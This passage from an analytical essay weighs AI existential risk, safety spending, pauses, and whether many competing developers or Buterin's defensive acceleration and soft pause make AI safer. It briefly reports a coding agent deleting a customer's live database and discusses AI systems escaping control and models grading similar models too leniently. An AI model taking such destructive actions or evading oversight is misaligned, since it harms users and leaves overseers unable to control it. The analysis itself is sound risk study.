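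Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether mortality falls. When Jones lowers the discount rate at γ = 2, the acceptable risk for a singularity falls from 7% to 3% if mortality stays the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if mortality halves. His planner adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, so it places a high value on lower mortality, which makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%. Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, and he notes that many would reject this.

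An online extension of *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* also considers pauses. Its author found an error in the code in August 2025, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and calculates how much to spend on safety. In his baseline case, AI carries a 1% extinction risk over the next ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. The recommended amount is 15.8% of GDP a year, even if people care only about themselves. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the average is 8.1%, though in a third of them the recommended amount is zero.

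These figures look about ten times too favourable to spending. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of income, or about $134,000 per American. It cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at Jones's value of $10 million a life. The calculation seems to include the cost of one year of spending but the benefit of ten. With the cost of all ten years included, the baseline recommendation is to spend nothing, and 15.8% is the right share for a risk of 10%. In the survey Jones cites, researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also spends nothing on safety at today's hazard rate, which is equivalent to Jones's 1% over a decade.

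### Whether the danger ends

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent the means to destroy themselves, and either learn restraint or perish. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this hypothesis is probably false, though many arguments about extinction risk depend on it.

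At a constant risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect to last only four more centuries. Halving this century's risk would then add half a century to humanity's expected future, and it would add the same if the constant risk were 2%. For safety work to have the enormous value its advocates often claim, the danger must be temporary. The dangerous period must be short, because at 20% a century humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries but only an 11% chance of surviving ten. The risk afterwards must also be very low, because even at 1% a century the expected future is only 99 centuries.

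If Thorstad is right, the first model's speed-up can't make permanent survival possible and may shorten the time humanity has. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that earlier writers mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without defending it, and they offer the wealth model as a reason to believe it. The model shows how the danger could end if one planner controlled safety spending for everyone. That makes the hypothesis more plausible but gives little evidence that the world is on such a path.

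### Safety work that needs time

AI may be the worst case for the argument, because its main danger is a transition risk that safety work can reduce before the transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a rough guess of 50% for the chance that a superintelligence built that year would have caused an existential catastrophe, and guesses that each year of research on aligning AI with human goals lowers that chance by about one percentage point. For other risks, it uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which add up to less than half a percent a century for natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage. A year's delay therefore adds under 0.005 percentage points of state risk and removes about 200 times as much AI risk. Even if the state risk were 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, delay would remove ten times as much risk as it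 added.

According to the same account, the strongest reason to hurry is the danger from other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, which an aligned superintelligence could help control. The comparison also depends on a guess about how quickly safety research reduces risk. If a year of research lowered the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, delay would be more dangerous at a hazard of 0.1%. Binder's rule, in the previous section, uses the same comparison.

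Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results don't rule out slowing AI, because they concern growth that speeds up everything in proportion. Their own counterexample is safety research that progresses with calendar time while AI accelerates. The bacteria that survived a slowly rising antibiotic dose also needed time to acquire a second mutation.

AI can speed up safety research too, so the outcome depends on which kind of research gains more. For example, if superintelligence is ten years away and AI assistance triples the speed of capability research, the launch comes after 3.3 years. The launch risk in this example is 50% today, and safety research cuts it at a rate of 5% a year. The last two columns give humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

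| Speed of safety research | Risk at launch | Survival, other hazards 0.1% a year | Survival, other hazards 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up of either kind | 30% | 69% | 63% |
| Unchanged | 42% | 57% | 56% |
| Doubled | 36% | 64% | 62% |
| Tripled | 30% | 69% | 67% |
| Quadrupled | 26% | 74% | 72% |

At the lower hazard, the acceleration helps only if safety research becomes at least 2.9 times as fast, nearly matching capability research. At the higher hazard, 2.2 times is enough.

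Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to expect AI's dangers to arrive before its benefits. Production is a chain of tasks, and the weakest link limits output. Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, so large gains come only once AI can do nearly all the tasks. Causing harm may require breaking only one link. Someone could use an AI that excels at software engineering, but little else, to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where wealth pays for safety, the hazard would then rise before the wealth does. Jones's argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capability research.

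Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce the risk from pandemics more than changing the pace of all research would. They also say that their results don't count against regulating dangerous technologies, because much of the benefit of growth in their models comes from strict regulation being adopted sooner.

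## Many competing AI developers as a safeguard

The models in the last two sections give AI one launch date or one rate of progress, as though a single planner were in charge. But companies in several countries are competing to build it. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the computing company Extropic, thinks this competition protects people. He co-founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement under the name Beff Jezos.

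### Verdon's case for variance

Verdon set out the idea in December 2023 in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He said the movement began as a reaction to the suppression of variance in thought, research and how people run companies. In his view, competition among ideas, products, cultures and governments keeps a civilisation adaptable, because resources flow to whatever leads to growth. He made the same case to the physicist Stephen Hsu on the podcast Manifold in 2026. He compared a free market to many walkers exploring a landscape, and said a central authority can sample only a little of it, however clever it is.

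To support the parallel with evolution, Verdon cites the geneticist Ronald Fisher, who showed that selection raises a population's average growth faster when its members differ more. Suppose half of an industry's capital is in firms that grow by a factor of 1.0 a year and half in firms that grow by 1.2, so the average is 1.1. A year later the faster-growing firms hold a larger share, and the average is 1.109. If the factors are 0.8 and 1.4, the average also starts at 1.1 but rises to 1.182, a gain nine times as large. If all the firms are alike, the average doesn't rise. This works only if weak firms shrink without harming the strong ones.

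Variety can also provide fault tolerance, so a system keeps working when some of its parts fail. Verdon used to work on quantum computers, which spread each piece of information over many components so that one fault doesn't destroy it. He contrasted this with OpenAI in November 2023, when a few board members came close to bringing down the company. Because Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral were also building AI, he said, nobody had to trust any one developer too much.

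He sees concentrated control as the greatest danger. An organisation with far better AI than everyone else could predict and dominate them, especially if it worked with a government. Good leaders would not remove the danger, since concentrated power attracts people who want to seize it, so he wants open-source AI to stay close behind the leading companies.

Verdon expects the market to make AI safer too. He thinks whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so customers will avoid unreliable products and developers will compete to make reliable ones. He compares this to people turning wolves into dogs. Lex Fridman raised the opposing view of the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who also describes AI development as evolution but argues that selection will favour AIs over people. Verdon replied that, for now, people keep running only the AIs that are useful to them.

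The comparison with dogs depends on each dangerous wolf having harmed only a few people, so that selection could remove it and continue. A market is much worse at selecting against a rare disaster that nobody has seen. Suppose a careful firm grows by 10% a year, while a careless one grows by 30% but has a 1% yearly chance of causing a global catastrophe. If they start at the same size, after ten years the careless firm is more than five times as large, and there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe has yet happened to warn its customers. Liability doesn't help much if the damage exceeds what the firm could pay.

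### Falling cultural variety

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument about culture. Humans once lived in many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink or copy their neighbours. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged most of them into a few large ones. Selection now has fewer cultures to act on, while conditions and customs change faster than before. Hanson concludes that modern culture is drifting into habits that will not sustain it, and his main example is birth rates too low to replace the population.

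Fisher's arithmetic supports the general point, since selection among cultures needs cultures that differ. But low birth rates could also be due to housing costs and later marriage, so they don't show on their own that cultural selection has failed. Hanson's argument is also about failures that stay local. A culture with few children shrinks over generations and leaves room for others, such as the Amish, who have many. That is a good reason to value cultural variety, but it doesn't show that having a variety of AI developers is safe.

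### Two calculations with ten developers

Suppose ten developers each try to build an AI that solves some urgent problem, such as designing a vaccine in a pandemic. Each has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, and one success is enough. The chance that all ten fail is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. Verdon has this case in mind when he talks about fault tolerance.

Now suppose each of the ten developers has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that ends everything. The chance that all of them avoid it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of catastrophe.

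| Independent developers | All fail, when each fails half the time | At least one catastrophe, when each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 3% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 64% |

A real developer could bring about either result. Suppose each has a 50% chance of success, a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 45% chance of failing harmlessly, and a good outcome requires at least one success and no catastrophe. With n developers its probability is

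0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, and the second subtracts the chance that everybody fails harmlessly. The result is 50% for one developer, 77% for four, which is the best number, and 60% for ten. If each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is 0.5%, the best number is seven. If it is above 25%, one developer is better than two.

Verdon described a similar threshold in quantum computing, where adding components introduces more errors than it corrects unless the components are good enough. Ten developers would each need a catastrophe risk of about 0.5% to be as safe together as one developer with a risk of 5%. Competition probably raises each developer's risk instead, because a developer that stops to run more tests may lose its lead.

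A lone developer could bring permanent tyranny, which is the danger Verdon fears most and is also an absorbing state. Suppose a monopoly has the same 5% risk of catastrophe and some further chance of leading to tyranny, while competition rules tyranny out. Ten developers are then safer only if the chance of tyranny under a monopoly is above 37%. If each developer's catastrophe risk is 1%, that threshold drops to about 9%. Verdon's conclusion is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks that AI catastrophes are unlikely and tyranny is likely, but he gives no figures for either. He told Fridman that the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the chance of doom, yet he also said that abuse of centralised power was much more likely than the scenarios that worry his opponents.

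Hsu objected that people who fear AI would accept plenty of variance if they could reduce the risk of things going very badly for humans. Verdon answered that they "can't make that trade", because disruptive innovations come from the same tails of the distribution as disasters. Here "variance" means the spread of possible outcomes, whereas his earlier point about competition concerned variety among developers. People often avoid the worst outcomes without giving up the best ones, as Bernoulli's merchant did when he bought insurance. Verdon's own proposal to hold deployers liable is an attempt to do the same. According to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, he also granted in a debate that some technologies might need to be banned.

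Verdon also compares a cautious civilisation to an investor who keeps her money safe by staying out of the market, so it doesn't grow. But unlike an investor, a civilisation can't choose how much to stake on a launch that could kill everyone.

### Developers that fail together

Both calculations assume that the developers fail independently. If they all fail or succeed together, ten developers are no better or worse than one. For cases in between, suppose that with probability ρ all ten share a single result, and otherwise their results are independent. The correlation between any two developers is then ρ.

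| Correlation of failures | All ten fail, when each fails half the time | At least one catastrophe, when each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 23% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% |

A modest correlation between failures removes most of the protection, as it did for lizards on two islands. A correlation of 0.2 makes total failure a hundred times as likely but reduces the risk of catastrophe by less than a fifth.

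AI models do share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking wrong answers at random on questions with four possible answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies.

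Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, with models' mistakes becoming more alike as the models became more capable. Models used to grade other models' answers also favoured those similar to themselves. Companies increasingly use AI to check AI, and a second developer's system is a weak check if it misses the same flaws.

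Wrong answers on a test are only indirect evidence about catastrophes. Two models could choose the same wrong answer about chemistry and still behave differently when given a chance to deceive their users. But some likely causes of the shared errors, such as similar training data and methods, could also produce shared dangerous behaviour. Developers who deploy at different times might at least learn from the first failure, if it was small enough to survive.

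Competing AI developers also depend on the same suppliers. Verdon himself calls the hardware supply chain a point of failure, since Nvidia dominated AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan made most of the advanced ones, and ASML made the machines that print them. He says he wants to "explode the variance" of ways to build AI, and his company is developing a different kind of chip. Until such alternatives exist, an attack on one of these firms could set back every developer at once.

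### Failures that stay local and failures that spread

The AI failures seen so far have mostly stayed local. In July 2025 a coding agent run by Replit deleted a customer's live database. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Verdon cites a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government that, by his account, left the company without control over who could use its most powerful model. He thinks the dispute would have mattered little if OpenAI and xAI had had comparable models. Other developers carried on in all three cases.

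This record is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten developers each had a 5% chance a year of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of three years without one would still be 21%. People can only look back on a record without such a catastrophe. Today's systems may also be less dangerous than later ones. The incidents show that local failures are common, which is what both sides would expect.

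Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People keep drawing balls and cannot put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made them from sand in a microwave oven.

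Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, calls such inventions "recipes for ruin": simple instructions, cheap to follow, that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks people will probably find one if discovery continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He offers this as an opinion, based partly on how surprising nuclear chain reactions were to the physicists who discovered them. He also mentions an experiment in which researchers accidentally made the mouse virus mousepox far deadlier.

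Nielsen's argument applies directly to Verdon's wish to spread AI as widely as possible. A perfectly obedient AI would still be dangerous in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to acquire weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. The number of independent chances of catastrophe would then depend on how many people had the AI as well as how many companies made it. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 63%.

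Verdon answers that better AI can defend against attacks, in an endless contest between offence and defence. Nielsen agrees that danger depends on what defences exist. For example, a pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. But he thinks there may be recipes that nobody can defend against, and that the only protection from those would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

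AI therefore resembles the case where one success is enough when the danger is a faulty product, a company's collapse or a government's abuse of a single supplier. It resembles the case where one failure is enough when the danger is a system that escapes control or a weapon that spreads, and nobody else can stop it. The value of competition as a safeguard depends largely on how often others could stop such a system or weapon, and there is little evidence about this for AI much more capable than today's.

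### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has looked for a way to keep the variety while reducing the failures that spread. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that maximising profit won't automatically lead to the right direction. Podcast hosts at 80,000 Hours noted that the essay was praised both by people who wanted to speed up AI and by people who feared it.

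Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". By this he means that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choose ones that don't hand more power to a central authority. He criticises decentralised acceleration without defence, a position close to Verdon's. He says that where attack is easier than defence, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and taking permanent control. He also sees a danger in defence without decentralisation, because the central authority may itself be the threat.

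His main illustration is a pandemic in 2042. Cheap air testers detect the virus, ventilation and filters already slow its spread, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people wear masks when a tester detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive. Each case then leads to less than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies out. The measures stop a local outbreak from becoming a global one, though they don't prevent the virus from appearing.

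The ten-developer calculation shows how well such defences would have to work. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, and the others together can contain it with probability d. If d is 50%, the total risk is 22%. If d is about 90%, ten developers are as safe as a single developer whose failures nobody could contain. Above that, competition is safer than such a monopoly, and Verdon would be right. The calculation also assumes that the defenders' systems don't share the attacker's flaw.

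Buterin says the most convincing criticism of his first essay was that defences might take half a century to build, while AI as capable as people could be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. He responds with two further measures. The first is legal liability, which he would extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause harm, so that they have a reason to secure their systems. The second is the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, which he would use only if liability isn't enough.

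Under this "soft pause", industrial AI chips would run only if three major international bodies each provided a signature every week. The signatures would cover every device at once, so nobody could keep one favoured data centre running while others stopped. If each body independently had a 90% chance of recognising a real emergency and refusing to sign, at least one would refuse 99.9% of the time. But if each also had a 5% chance of refusing without good reason, the chips would stop needlessly 14% of the time. The designer wants one missing signature to stop every chip because a needless pause, unlike a missed catastrophe, can be reversed.

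Verdon would probably call the switch a central point of failure that would attract people who seek power. Buterin reduces that danger by requiring that at least one of the three bodies have no military ties, and by letting them stop computing for everyone but not choose who may continue. He has no complete answer for armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster and which are usually exempt from safety rules. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises another problem, that the programme works only if builders keep following its criteria for generations after its current supporters have died.

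The two men debated their positions on a podcast in 2026. The summary in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes Buterin as calling for more careful acceleration to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. They agree about the danger of concentrated power and differ mostly about how much weight to give loss of control.

Late in 2026 Buterin also objected to a proposal that would give up variety for safety. Under "Plan C", described by the writer Scott Alexander, a supposedly safe company would seek a decisive lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reports his fear that the plan would create mistrust even among developers who care about safety. He wanted to widen defensive capacity, increase access to models that anyone can download, and split the weights of other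 models (the numbers that make them work). EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* adds that he favoured international oversight.

### Long shots

Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely might welcome an uncoordinated race for a different reason. If careful, coordinated development will probably fail, a race in which everyone tries something different might at least widen the range of outcomes. Similarly, founders whose company is about to run out of money often hear that they should take big risks, and a bird that expects to starve before morning should choose the feeding patch with the more variable yield.

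Suppose a safety effort succeeds only if its quality clears some threshold, and the coordinated plan has a 5% chance of doing so. If a race doubled the spread of possible quality without lowering the average, the chance would rise to 21%. But haste would probably lower the average. If that doubled the gap between the average and the threshold, the chance would return to 5%, and a wider gap would make the race worse than the coordinated plan. If the coordinated plan instead had a 60% chance, doubling the spread would reduce it to 55% even if the average stayed the same.

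Having many participants doesn't necessarily add useful spread either. Suppose ten developers each have a long-shot plan with a 10% chance of working.

| What a failed attempt does | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| Harms nobody, so the others can still succeed | 65% |
| Nothing, because the first launch settles the result | 10% |
| Destroys everyone | 1 in 10 billion |

The long-shot argument depends on the situation in the first row, but most people who expect catastrophe believe they are in one of the other two. If the first launch settles everything, a race also tends to leave the decision to launch to the least careful developer.

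Unlike the bird, humanity probably has time to wait. At the guessed hazard of 0.1% a year from other causes, it would have a 90% chance of surviving the next century without superintelligence. If safety work cut the launch risk by 10% a year, even a risk of 99% would fall to about 18% during the 16-year delay that is optimal in Bostrom's model. The gain from extra spread is small compared with that reduction.

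A race would be the better gamble if a pause were impossible, if safety work made no progress, and if one developer's failed attempt left the others free to continue.
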